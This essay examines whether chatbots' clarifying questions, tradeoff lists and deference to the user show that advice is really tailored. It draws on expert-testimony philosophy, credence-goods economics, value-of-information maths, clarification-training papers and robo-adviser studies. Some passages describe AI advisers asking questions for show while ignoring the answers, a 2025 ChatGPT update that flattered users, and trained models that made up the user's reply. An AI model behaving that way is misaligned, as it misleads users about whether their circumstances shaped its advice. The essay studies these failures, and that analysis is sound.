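# Clarifying questions and option lists as signs of tailored AI advice

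## Why would a novice take questions and option lists as signs of tailored advice?

People ask AI chatbots for advice about their jobs, health, money and relationships. Good advice on these matters usually depends on who is asking. Tailored advice is advice whose content depends, in the right way, on the user's circumstances and values. When a chatbot asks about the user's situation or lays out the options, its advice can look tailored even if it ignores everything the user said. Philosophers who study testimony and economists who study expert services worked on versions of this problem long before chatbots existed.

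A user might ask a chatbot whether to rent or buy a home. The chatbot asks how long they expect to stay in the area, and they type "about ten years". The chatbot then lists both options. Buying builds up an asset but ties up savings and brings repair bills, while renting keeps the user free to move but exposes them to rent rises. The chatbot adds that the choice is the user's own and recommends buying.

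When a chatbot asks how long a user plans to stay and then recommends buying a home, the exchange looks like a proper consultation. Length of stay does matter, because a buyer pays upfront fees that take years to recoup. But the user has seen the chatbot's response to only one answer, so they can't tell whether that answer affected the recommendation. Had they typed "two years", the chatbot might have recommended renting, or it might still have recommended buying and changed only the number in the sentence.

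A process marker is a visible behaviour during advising. The exchange contains three: the question, the list of tradeoffs, and the remark that the choice belongs to the user. The recommendation, which the user would like to judge but cannot, is not a process marker.

### The novice's problem

Here, a novice is a person who lacks the expertise to judge the content of advice directly. The standard modern treatment of the novice's position is the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which asks how a layperson can reasonably trust one supposed expert over another when the two disagree. Goldman traces the problem to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman's novice either has no opinions in the field or has too little confidence in them to judge the experts by them, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert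 before having to decide.

A novice can then either assess the issue directly or assess the people who testify about it, according to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). The first strategy is unpromising because experts' advantage comes from training that the novice lacks. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) gives some support to this. In its experiment on AI-assisted test-taking, experts mostly used the assistant as a sanity check and were more likely to spot and ignore its fabrications. Non-experts turned to it when they were unsure of the answer, and often missed the fabrications.

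So the novice needs indirect evidence. Goldman points out that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. He lists five sources of such reasons: the arguments that experts offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, evidence of interests and biases, and track records. He had public disputes between rival experts in mind. Personal advice is a harder case, and most of these sources work poorly for it.

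A novice who tries to judge an adviser's arguments can check only some of the statements in them. Goldman calls these statements exoteric and the ones the novice cannot check esoteric. In the rent-or-buy exchange, the forecasts of prices and rents are esoteric. The user can confirm little beyond what they typed themselves, and finding "ten years" repeated correctly in the reply shows that the chatbot retained the detail but doesn't show that it affected the advice. Goldman allows that a novice can learn something from a debate in which one expert rebuts every point and the other has no reply, but a single adviser has no opponent. That leaves the novice with fluency, which Goldman distrusts because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem well informed through "stylistic polish". He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people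 pay well for it.

Agreement among experts fares no better, for a reason that Goldman works out in probabilities. Let H be a claim and X an expert who believes it. The weight of X's belief as evidence is the ratio

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply that ratio by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

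Suppose Y follows X as a disciple follows a guru. Y is then as likely to agree when H is false as when it is true, so the second ratio equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if Y has only an 80% chance of copying X, provided the chance is 80% in both cases. David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent experts does not hold in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, a user who pastes the same question into a second chatbot has limited reason to be reassured when it agrees, because two models trained on much the same text may share the same errors. A general consensus that buying suits long stays also would not show that either chatbot had applied it to this user.

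Credentials are of some use because they certify that someone has mastered the methods and basic facts of a field. A user can infer from them that an adviser understands mortgages, but not that the adviser took the ten years into account. Evidence about an adviser's interests is more useful, and Goldman thinks it is among the easier kinds for a novice to get. He reports a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A home buyer can likewise be wary of an estate agent who earns a commission on the sale, but it is much less clear what to look for with a chatbot.

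Goldman rates track records as the best source of evidence, but here they fail worst. They work because novices can sometimes check later what only an expert could judge at the time. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in the street will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who cannot diagnose an engine can hear it start again after a repair. Someone who follows the advice to buy a home waits years for the result and never finds out how renting would have gone. A rising market also makes bad advice look better. Most people make the decision too rarely to build up a record, and whether it went well depends partly on what they wanted from a home.

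With so little else to go on, it is natural for the user to look at how the adviser behaved.

### Advice as a credence good

Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after consuming it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding it to an existing classification of goods. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter illustrate that classification with everyday purchases in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Buyers already know what petrol is like, can inspect clothes before paying, and have to drink a wine to judge it. With a credence good, the seller knows more than the buyer before the purchase and often still does afterwards (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020).

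Car repair is the usual example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a customer who can tell whether the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. The mechanic may do too little (undertreatment), do more than the fault requires (overtreatment), or do the small job and bill for the large one (overcharging). They cite a survey estimate that more than half of auto repairs in the United States were unnecessary, and a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The Swiss finding is consistent with overtreatment, though doctors' families may also differ from other people in their health or their willingness to have surgery.

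Some of the market models in that survey settle into an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone, where every treated customer gets the same treatment regardless of the diagnosis. The diagnosis still takes place, but it doesn't affect what follows. The rent-or-buy exchange has the same structure, with the chatbot's question as the diagnosis and "buy" as the treatment.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, honest service requires, among other conditions, either that customers can verify which treatment they received or that a liability rule protects them from getting too little. The need for verification explains the old tip to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk. A chatbot's user can verify a little by reading the advice, but they have nothing like the replaced part to show that the recommendation is connected to the answer they gave.

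*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) extends this theory to language models, the systems behind chatbots, when they play the expert. It predicts that using a model as the expert makes little difference to consumers who assume that experts pursue their own profit. If consumers can observe that the model's objective is the largest total payoff for both sides, they stop expecting undertreatment but still expect to pay too much. These predictions are derived from assumptions about rational buyers, and the condition in the second is hard to meet because a person typing a question about mortgages cannot see the model's objective.

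### The good reason for heeding the markers

It is reasonable for a novice to notice the question, because an adviser cannot reliably fit advice to circumstances it does not know. If nobody has told the chatbot how long the user will stay, its recommendation can match the length of stay only by luck, and asking is the obvious way to find out.

Guessing a user's expertise is a poor substitute for asking about it. In the test-taking experiment, novices often copied the exam questions nearly word for word, so their queries were longer and contained more jargon than the researchers had expected. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* notes that a system inferring expertise from wording could therefore mistake beginners for experts and give them terse, technical replies. Novices are also bad at volunteering what matters, so an adviser that asks the right question supplies a skill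 they lack. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), which studies people using language models for machine-learning problems, reviews earlier work in which novices struggled to ask good questions, pick out relevant results and verify the answers they got.

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), draft guidance from the research organisation Forethought, includes model conversations. In one, a product manager is tempted to leave his job and says he wants something more meaningful. The scripted adviser asks what he means by that, and explains that some meanings point towards mission-driven organisations while others have more to do with the size of the company or the type of role. The home buyer was also asked a sensible question, but wasn't told how different answers would change the advice.

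The other two markers also have a sound rationale. A list of tradeoffs lets users apply preferences they never stated, such as a strong dislike of debt. An adviser who leaves the choice to the user recognises that the user will live with the result and that some of what matters is theirs to weigh. An adviser can do both without using the ten years.

### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on the markers runs as follows.

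1. The novice can see the process markers but cannot see whether the answers shaped the advice.
2. The markers are cheap. An adviser that does not tailor can produce them at about the same cost as one that does.
3. The markers are separable from the use of the answers. An adviser can ask, list and defer, and still give the advice it would have given anyway.
4. Advisers gain by showing the markers whether or not they tailor.
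5. So the markers will accompany untailored advice nearly as often as tailored advice, and their presence is weak evidence of tailoring.

The first premise is about users, so supporting it requires experiments on them. Researchers would have to show that people notice the markers and draw conclusions from them, but fail to notice when an adviser has ignored their answers. If people could reliably tell when this happened, the argument would fail.

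Whether a question is a sign of tailored advice depends on the difference in effort it takes from advisers that tailor and advisers that do not. This difference is the central quantity in signalling theory, the economics of behaviour that others read as a sign of hidden quality. A chatbot seems to need little effort to produce a question, which can be one line of text, but even a long and searching interview might take great effort from both kinds of adviser and still not distinguish them.

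To test whether advice depends on a user's answer, one can change that answer, hold everything else fixed, and compare the recommendations. One clear case is enough to prove that an adviser can ask a question without tailoring its advice to the answer. Showing that this happens often takes many cases, across different questions and advisers. A single unchanged recommendation proves little, since "buy" may be right whether the user answers ten years or twelve. In decision theory, the expected gain from learning an answer before choosing is called its value of information, and an answer has this value only if some possible answer would change the choice.

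The fourth premise needs evidence of what advisers gain by using the markers: more customers, better ratings, protection from complaints or, for a language model, higher scores in training. Companies' statements of intent are partial evidence. OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that when a user asks a question such as whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through by "asking questions, weighing pros and cons" and should not give an answer. Its *Intellectual freedom by design* also describes helping people "make up their own minds". All three markers are therefore part of a stated design aim for at least one widely used chatbot. These statements don't show that training rewards the markers, let alone that it rewards them when the advice ignores the user's answers.

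Some evidence also suggests that chatbots show the markers less reliably than the sceptic supposes. The Forethought note tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on several high-stakes scenarios and found that they often gave detailed analysis without the context needed to make it useful. In a scenario about dividing computing power between teams, they gave opinions when they should have asked about constraints. This was a couple of days' exploratory work by one person, who calls the conclusions very tentative. But if advisers that do not tailor their advice often fail to ask questions, then being asked one is better evidence of tailoring than step 5 of the argument allows.

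Step 5 is also narrower than it may sound. It concerns the presence of the markers. A chatbot that asked nothing, and had no other source of information about the user, could not have tailored its advice to them, so the lack of a question can be telling even where a question would have been uninformative. (A user who has already explained everything in the first message is a different case, and Forethought's draft rightly tells the adviser to go ahead and recommend once it has enough context.)

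### Deception, habit and training

The argument involves fraud in only some cases. For example, an estate agent who has already decided to sell a client a house, but asks about the client's plans for the sake of appearances, is deceiving the client.

But people also ask out of habit, and a bank clerk working through a form may sincerely believe that every box on it matters. The organisation theorists Martha Feldman and James March wrote that people in organisations "gather information and do not use it". Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises their explanations. The people who collect information are often not those who use it. Managers gather too much because others will later judge their decisions with hindsight. Collecting information also symbolises competence, which reassures everybody that the decision was sound.

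Training could give a language model the same pattern without anyone intending it. If the people or programs that score its replies give higher scores to conversations with a question and a balanced list, without checking whether the user's answer would change the recommendation, training will favour the question and the list but do little to make the recommendation depend on the answer. Feedback has gone wrong in a related way before. OpenAI acknowledged that a 2025 update had made ChatGPT too agreeable, so that it sometimes said what sounded nice instead of what would help. The company withdrew the update and changed how it used feedback. That episode concerned flattery, and experiments would be needed to find out whether anything similar has happened with clarifying questions.

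The three cases look alike on the screen, and the sceptical argument applies to all of them because its fourth premise concerns rewards rather than motives. They differ in what else might help the novice. The novice can expose the estate agent by looking into the adviser's interests, which is the item on Goldman's list that holds up best for personal advice. The same check would reveal nothing against the clerk, who has no stake in the outcome and would sincerely say that the answers had been taken into account.

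## When does a question shape the advice, and when is it ritual?

The value of information measures how much a question can improve advice. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) build a question-asking AI assistant on this idea. They credit the idea to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961).

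### What an answer is worth

According to *Decision Theory*, a philosophical introduction to the subject, people who do not know which situation they are in should judge how probable each one is and pick the option with the greatest expected benefit. They calculate an option's expected benefit by multiplying its benefit in each situation by the probability of that situation and adding up the results.

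Here is the choice between renting and buying with invented numbers. Of the people who ask, 60% will stay in the area for a long time and 40% for a short time. Buying is worth 10 points to someone who stays long and −5 to someone who leaves soon. Renting is worth 2 points to either. An adviser who knows nothing about the user can expect

buy: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4

rent: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2

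and should recommend buying. Now suppose the adviser asks how long the user will stay, gets a truthful answer, and recommends buying to long stayers and renting to short stayers. The expected benefit becomes

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8.

The value of information is the expected benefit of choosing after the answer, minus the expected benefit of the best choice made without it. In symbols,

VOI = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[u(a) | x] − maxₐ E[u(a)],

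where x runs over the possible answers, a over the options, and u(a) is the benefit of option a. Here it is 6.8 − 4 = 2.8. An adviser who asks the same question and then tells everyone to buy still delivers 4, exactly as if nobody had asked.

All of the 2.8 points come from short stayers, who make up 40% of users and each gain 7 points by renting instead of buying. Long stayers should buy whether or not the adviser listens to them.

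Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set out the general result behind the example. Before hearing an answer, an adviser cannot expect it to shift their beliefs in a particular direction, because the beliefs they might end up with average out to the ones they already hold. So if the adviser will recommend the same thing whatever the user types, asking does not change the recommendation's expected benefit. An adviser who picks the best option after each answer cannot expect to do worse by asking, as long as asking doesn't change the options or their payoffs and has no downside of its own.

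In practice, asking takes the user some time, and a question is often worth less than 2.8. If the user has already mentioned moving to be near their grandchildren, the adviser might put the chance of a long stay at 95%. The question is then worth only 0.05 × 7 = 0.35, which may not justify the time it takes to answer. People also misjudge their own plans. If their answers are right only 80% of the time, the question is worth 1.28. Below about 63%, an adviser is right to recommend buying even to users who say they will leave soon, because their answer is too weak to outweigh the odds of a long stay.

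The value of the answer also depends on what the adviser can recommend. It is worth 2.8 to an adviser who could suggest renting, but nothing to an estate agent who will only sell houses.

### Four ways for a question to fail

The table compares five advisers in the rent-or-buy example, leaving out the small cost of asking.

| What the adviser does | Advice to long stayers | Advice to short stayers | Average benefit |
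|---|---|---|---|
| Does not ask | Buy | Buy | 4 |
| Asks and uses the answer well | Buy | Rent | 6.8 |
| Asks and ignores the answer | Buy | Buy | 4 |
| Asks, repeats the answer and ignores it | Buy, "given your long stay" | Buy, "even for a short stay" | 4 |
| Asks and uses the answer backwards | Rent | Buy | −0.8 |

Some questions are useless because no answer would change the advice. Suppose the user's employer offers a cheap flat, so that renting is worth 12 points however long the user stays. Renting now beats buying for everyone, so the recommendation to rent is correct whatever the user answers, and asking about length of stay wastes a few seconds.

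Ignoring an answer that does matter is a more serious failure, because users lose 2.8 points on average. In both cases the question is a ritual, meaning that the advice stays the same whatever the user answers. Telling a harmless ritual from a harmful one requires knowing which option is best for each kind of user, which a novice does not know.

An adviser can also mention the user's answer without using it, which is cosmetic personalisation. For example, "Even for a short stay, buying gets you onto the ladder" mentions the user's short stay, but the adviser would have given the same advice whatever the user had answered.

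Finally, an adviser can misuse the answer. One who asks how long people plan to stay, then tells long stayers to rent and short stayers to buy, does worse than one who never asks. Milder mistakes are easier to imagine, such as treating "maybe five years" as a few months, or using the length of stay to decide how large a house to buy rather than whether to buy one.

### Why dependence on the answer is not enough

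Answer-dependence is how much the final advice would change if the user had answered differently. Tailored advice needs it when the user's circumstances should affect the recommendation and the adviser can learn them only from the answer. A recommendation that is the same for every answer can't take those circumstances into account.

An adviser who gets everything backwards depends on the answer as much as a good one does. Both switch between recommending buying and renting when the answer changes, but the good adviser delivers 6.8 points and the backwards one delivers −0.8.

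Experiments with AI systems similarly show that a system can react to a user's answers without serving the user well. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) let each of several systems ask simulated users five questions about how they wanted a problem explained. They scored the resulting explanations on a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is a response written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. They also recorded how often a system's next question differed when two users whose conversations had been identical until then gave different answers.

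CollabLLM, a model trained for general interactivity, changed its follow-up question in 28–44% of these cases but scored only 20–26. It kept asking about generic topics such as the user's background. An approach that asked nothing and assumed every user had average preferences scored 72–82. A model the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, asked every user the same questions about competition mathematics. It scored below the no-questions approach on three of the four sets of problems. CAPE, the researchers' own method, changed its follow-up question in 39–62% of cases and scored 77–87. It learns in advance which preferences tend to go together, so an answer about one also helps it guess others.

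This measure concerns only the next question, and an answer can affect the next question without affecting the final advice, or the reverse. A fixed questionnaire is not a ritual if the advice depends on how people fill it in. When Bose and colleagues made CAPE pick its questions at random, it still used the answers and needed only one extra question to do as well. When they removed its knowledge of how preferences go together, its score stayed near that of the no-questions approach however many questions it asked. In this experiment, then, what the system could work out from the answers mattered much more than which questions it chose.

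Measuring whether advice depends on a user's answers also requires deciding what counts as a change in the advice. Buying may be right for both a five-year and a fifteen-year stay, even though the right mortgage differs. Comparing only whether the advice is to buy or rent would miss that difference, while comparing the full text would count even a superficial mention of the user's answer as a change.

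### Asking only when the answer would help

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed REVOIR, an assistant that estimates the value of information before each reply. One version is for ambiguous factual questions.

1. A language model proposes five guesses at what the user means and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
2. The model drafts five possible clarifying questions.
3. For each question, it simulates the answer that a user would give under each guess, updates the weights, drafts a reply and scores how well that reply would serve the user.
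4. It subtracts a cost for the words that the user would have to read and write.
5. It asks the best question only if the result is higher than the estimated value of replying at once.

The method scores a question by how much the answer is expected to improve the reply, with a penalty for asking. It does not check afterwards whether the user's actual answer changed the actual reply. The same language model also simulates the user and grades the simulated replies, so its estimates can contain errors that the method cannot detect.

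REVOIR's gains on ambiguous factual questions were modest. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answering directly scored 0.49 out of 1, and REVOIR scored 0.55 while asking between five and six questions per conversation. The model scored only 0.62 even when given the correct answer to rephrase, so there was little room for improvement. Generating twenty attempts and picking among them scored slightly higher than REVOIR but used more than three times as much text. The results were clearer in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant had to cook while respecting unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given some example users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

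Language models played the users in these tests. In a small check, human judges agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether an answer would have satisfied them.

REVOIR used about half as many questions when users could correct a bad reply, since a correction supplies the same information as an answer. That is sensible when someone asks who played Santa in a film and gets an answer about the wrong version, because they know which film they meant. It helps much less with advice, because a novice told to buy when they should rent has no reason to object. An adviser who skips the question therefore cannot count on a correction later.

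In one result that went against the method, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly with some reasoning, beat all the approaches that asked questions. It tended to list the actor from every version of the film, leaving the reader to pick the right one. The scoring did not penalise length, but the result shows that a list can sometimes replace a question. A reply on housing could likewise give separate advice for long and short stays.

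### Why reducing uncertainty is a different goal

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the amount an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. In the housing example, asking about length of stay resolves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the user. Asking whether they were born in an odd or even month resolves 1 bit, if both are equally likely. A system that maximised information about the user would therefore ask about the month, even though the answer wouldn't change its advice.

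*CLAIM* (2026) partly avoids this problem by measuring uncertainty about the reply instead of about the user. Several language models answer the original query, and the method groups their answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. It then repeats this with each candidate question and a simulated response added, and selects the question that reduces the spread most. The birth-month question should score zero, because housing advice does not depend on it. However, a question that decides between two equally good mortgage lenders could still beat the question about length of stay, even though it would change only the wording of the advice and not how well it serves the user.

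Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version of REVOIR that aimed to reduce its uncertainty about what the user meant. With the small model, when the reply ended the conversation, this version asked up to nine questions per conversation and never scored above 0.54. It kept asking until it was fairly sure of the user's meaning, even after further certainty had stopped improving the reply. When users could correct its replies, its best score was slightly above REVOIR's (0.58 against 0.57). However, it needed about seven questions and corrections per conversation, while REVOIR needed fewer than four.

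*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach and defines a clarification by its answer. A clarified version of a question must have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original. The paper's example is "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Two clarified versions count as the same if they lead to the same answer. By this standard, "I'll stay ten years" and "I'll stay twelve years" are the same clarification if both lead to "buy", so asking which is true would clarify nothing.

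Their method, CircleClar, applies the definition to a particular model. It has the model list every plausible answer, write a clarified question to match each one, and then answer those questions afresh. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. If no answers remain, the model should decline to answer. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if several remain, it should ask the user which reading they meant.

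So the model asks only when it has already given different answers to different versions of the question. This comes closer than REVOIR or CLAIM to testing answer-dependence directly. It also makes a question's usefulness depend on the adviser. Asking which film the user meant won't help a model that has information only about the 2016 one, just as hearing about a short stay won't help the estate agent.

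CircleClar recovered the set of answers available to a model better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. On 100 hand-checked questions, it scored 74 out of 100 with GPT-5.4-mini, against 64 for an earlier method, but with the stronger GPT-5.5 it scored 69 and the earlier method 78. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that CircleClar treats all surviving answers alike, however unlikely the interpretation behind them, and that a model can return reliably to a false answer. CircleClar also doesn't account for stakes, so it would recommend asking about length of stay whether 40% of users leave early or 1% do, and whether a wrong choice loses them 7 points or almost nothing.

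### What training rewards

REVOIR and CircleClar steer a model while it is in use. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) instead presents CIGAsk, a method that trains the model through reinforcement learning on the sum of three rewards.

The first is for the final answer, according to how many words it shares with the correct one. Another, called counterfactual information gain, is for each question that the model asks:

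gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply).

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, and CIGAsk gives a reward of 0.3 times that. A vague question gets little reward. In one test case, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. When the model asked "Could you provide more context?", the user repeated the request and the model answered wrongly. When it asked "Which period are you asking about?", the user gave the year and the model answered correctly.

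The rest of the reward depends on whether the model asks a question. If the researchers labeled the query ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking at least one question and loses 0.3 for asking none. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear query.

Counterfactual information gain rewards the model for asking a question that draws out a helpful reply, even if the model then ignores that reply. A copy of the model that stays fixed during training estimates both probabilities, so the reward measures whether the reply would help a reader find the correct answer. Only the reward for the final answer gives the model in training a reason to use the reply.

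Li and colleagues removed the two added rewards in turn and tested the resulting 7-billion-parameter models on questions about financial tables. They measured accuracy as word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rewards besides the final answer | Accuracy overall | Accuracy after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain and bonus | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
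| Bonus only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |

The bonus caused most of the asking. The information-gain reward made the questions more productive, especially in a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. When trained with the bonus but without the information-gain reward, the small model asked about as often as the version trained with both, but its accuracy after asking fell to nearly zero, so it had learned to ask without gaining the benefit. The experiment doesn't show whether the small model asked useless questions or failed to use helpful replies, and each result comes from a single training run.

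Besides encouraging the model to ask questions, the bonus helped it ask them properly. Without the bonus, the share of botched questions roughly doubled. In many of these, the model wrote a question and then made up the user's reply.

Li and colleagues also describe InfoPO, a method that rewards a model when its own likely actions change after the user's reply. This is close to rewarding answer-dependence, so the reward, taken alone, would be just as large if those actions changed for the worse. Li and colleagues object that the model being trained also does the scoring, so the standard shifts as the model changes. When they scored CIGAsk's questions with the current model instead of the frozen copy, accuracy after asking dropped from 0.768 to 0.359. That test did not include InfoPO.

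To directly reward a model for making good use of a user's answer to a clarifying question, a trainer would have to vary the answer and check that the model gave the right recommendation each time. This is feasible for questions about a financial table, because the table contains the correct figure for each year. For someone deciding whether to buy a home, the trainer would first need to know what that person should do after each possible answer.

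## Do human and rule-based advisers ask without using the answers?

Researchers can most easily change a client's answer and compare the recommendations when the adviser is a program with fixed rules. A robo-adviser, for example, is a website that asks clients about things such as income, goals and attitude to losses, then recommends a portfolio, usually a mix of shares and bonds. Researchers can fill in its questionnaire thousands of times with different answers. They can't do that with a doctor or a human financial adviser, so the evidence on human advisers comes from account records, actors and hidden recorders.

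### Robo-advisers

In 2016 Tertilt and Scholz tested 13 robo-advisers from Germany, Britain and the United States by entering many combinations of answers and recording the resulting risk profiles and portfolios. *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (Ross, 2019) summarises their finding that some services asked questions that affected neither the risk assessment nor the advice. Most questionnaires also fell short on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether answers to related questions are consistent. Even the answers that the services used may therefore have been an unreliable guide to how much risk a client could bear.

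Scherer and Lehner (2022), in *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor*, criticise Tertilt and Scholz for comparing each question with the recommendation separately, without holding the other answers fixed. Their own study covers 16 German services that manage roughly three-quarters of the market's assets. In June 2021 they had a script fill in the questionnaires, which gave them about 243,000 pairs of client profile and recommended portfolio. For each service, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the recommended share of risky assets, mainly shares, from the answers. They then shuffled the answers to one question at random across the invented clients and measured how much accuracy the model lost:

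importance = R² with the original answers − R² with that question's answers shuffled,

where R² is the share of the variation in recommendations that the model accounts for. If a question has no influence on the advice, shuffling its answers costs nothing and its importance is zero. Five of the services show how much the results varied.

| Service | Answers in the model | Portfolios on offer | Most important answer | R², that answer alone | R², all answers |
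|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginmon | 8 | 10 | Attitude to risk | 100% | 100% |
| Solidvest | 8 | 3 | Attitude to risk | 100% | 100% |
| Scalable Capital | 7 | 76 | Attitude to risk | 89% | 97% |
| Zeedin | 8 | 19 | Investment goal | 77% | 89% |
| Visualvest | 8 | 7 | Experience | 22% | 57% |

At Ginmon and Solidvest, one answer about risk determined the recommendation, and the other seven made no difference. Whitebox, which asked four questions, worked the same way. Ginmon assigned exactly a tenth of the invented clients to each of its ten portfolios, which is what a single question with ten possible answers would produce. According to Scherer and Lehner, these three firms store the remaining answers and use them for purposes other than investment.

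Scalable Capital used more of its clients' answers, but gave them very unequal weight. The fitted model's coefficients imply that moving from the lowest to the highest tolerance for fluctuations adds about 56 percentage points to the share of risky assets, while moving from the shortest to the longest investment horizon adds about 1.4 points. The horizon answer therefore barely changes the recommendation, although Scherer and Lehner regard the idea that people with longer horizons should hold more shares as the mainstream academic view.

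A short list of portfolios limits how much clients' answers can change the advice. Twelve of the sixteen services offered ten portfolios or fewer, and Fidelity's 90,720 possible combinations of answers led to only seven portfolios. Whatever clients answered, Navigator put at most 63% of their money in risky assets, and Growney put in at least 30%.

Scherer and Lehner also conclude that hardly any service needed more than three answers to make its recommendation. That conclusion is less secure than the finding about Ginmon, Solidvest and Whitebox. At Navigator, using all nine answers instead of the top three raises R² from 58% to 78%. At Visualvest, all the answers together account for only 57% of the variation. Because a script supplied the inputs, the other 43% almost certainly comes from combinations of answers that the model did not capture. For example, a rule might cut the share of risky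 assets only when an inexperienced client claims to enjoy risk. Scherer and Lehner acknowledge that such interactions are likely.

Scherer and Lehner's larger complaint is about questions the services didn't ask. A young civil servant whose secure future salary makes up 90% of her wealth might sensibly put all her savings into shares, even if she dislikes risk, because shares would still be only a tenth of everything she has. A robo-adviser would need to ask about her job to work this out. Only one of the sixteen asked about the client's profession, and the answer had no significant effect. Scherer and Lehner suspect that firms prefer advice that clients find familiar and that would stand up in court. This is a guess, since they tested the websites and not the people who designed them. They also acknowledge that the theory they use to judge the advice may be incomplete.

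Robo-advisers do use some of what their clients tell them. Another group of researchers tested 53 platforms in Germany and the United States with three invented investors (conservative, moderate and aggressive) and collected 159 recommendations. The investor's risk profile was the most significant factor in the recommended mix, though platforms still disagreed widely about what to recommend to the same investor, especially the conservative one. This fits the German results, because a service needs to use the answer to only one question about risk to tell a conservative investor from an aggressive one. A test with three profiles can't show whether the other answers affected the advice.

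### Answers that come partly from the form

A portfolio can match a client's answers even when the wording or layout of the form has influenced those answers. In *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 3,000 experienced American investors and showed about half of them the answer options in reverse order. Asked how large a fall in a $100,000 investment they could tolerate over a year, 28% of people chose a 40% fall when it was at the bottom of the list, and 39% chose it when it was at the top. The order did not affect answers to factual questions, such as those about demographics.

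Yan and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with a Chinese robo-adviser, which scores clients on 11 questions and sorts them into five risk categories. Of the 3,542 clients who saw the most cautious options first, 48% landed in the highest-risk category, compared with 57% of the 3,599 who saw the riskiest options first. A client's category affects which products the service will sell them without a new questionnaire, and the report telling them their category nudges them towards a strategy with a matching name.

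The effect on what people bought is less certain. Among the 1,746 clients who bought portfolios that the robo-adviser managed, those who had seen the riskiest options first put an average of 3,280 yuan more into the "Aggressive" strategy, and the average purchase was 27,840 yuan. But the margin of error around that difference almost includes zero. That order also made clients 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy a managed portfolio, so the two groups of buyers may have differed in other ways. The shift in risk categories doesn't have this problem, because it covers everyone in the trial.

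Unreliable answers make a question less useful, and a firm can also skew the errors in answers about risk in whichever direction it likes. Yan and colleagues warn that a robo-adviser could steer clients towards products that suit the firm while appearing to follow the clients' preferences. Changing the answers and checking whether the portfolio changes would not reveal this steering.

### Human financial advisers

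*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014; *Journal of Finance*, 2017) found little sign that financial advisers in Canada tailored their advice, even though human advisers can ask follow-up questions and notice hesitation. Advisers directed clients into similar portfolios regardless of the clients' attitude to risk or stage of life. According to Alpha Architect's *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), the study's data cover about 5,900 advisers and 581,000 clients between 1999 and 2012, and include each client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation and financial knowledge.

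The comparison between client and adviser works roughly like this:

share of risky assets = effect of the client's traits + a constant for the adviser + remainder.

The constant measures how much riskier or safer an adviser's portfolios are than the clients' traits would predict. If advisers all fitted portfolios to those traits in the same way, the constants would be close to zero. The adviser's identity explained considerably more of the variation in portfolio risk than the client's traits did. Scherer and Lehner report that client traits explained only 12%.

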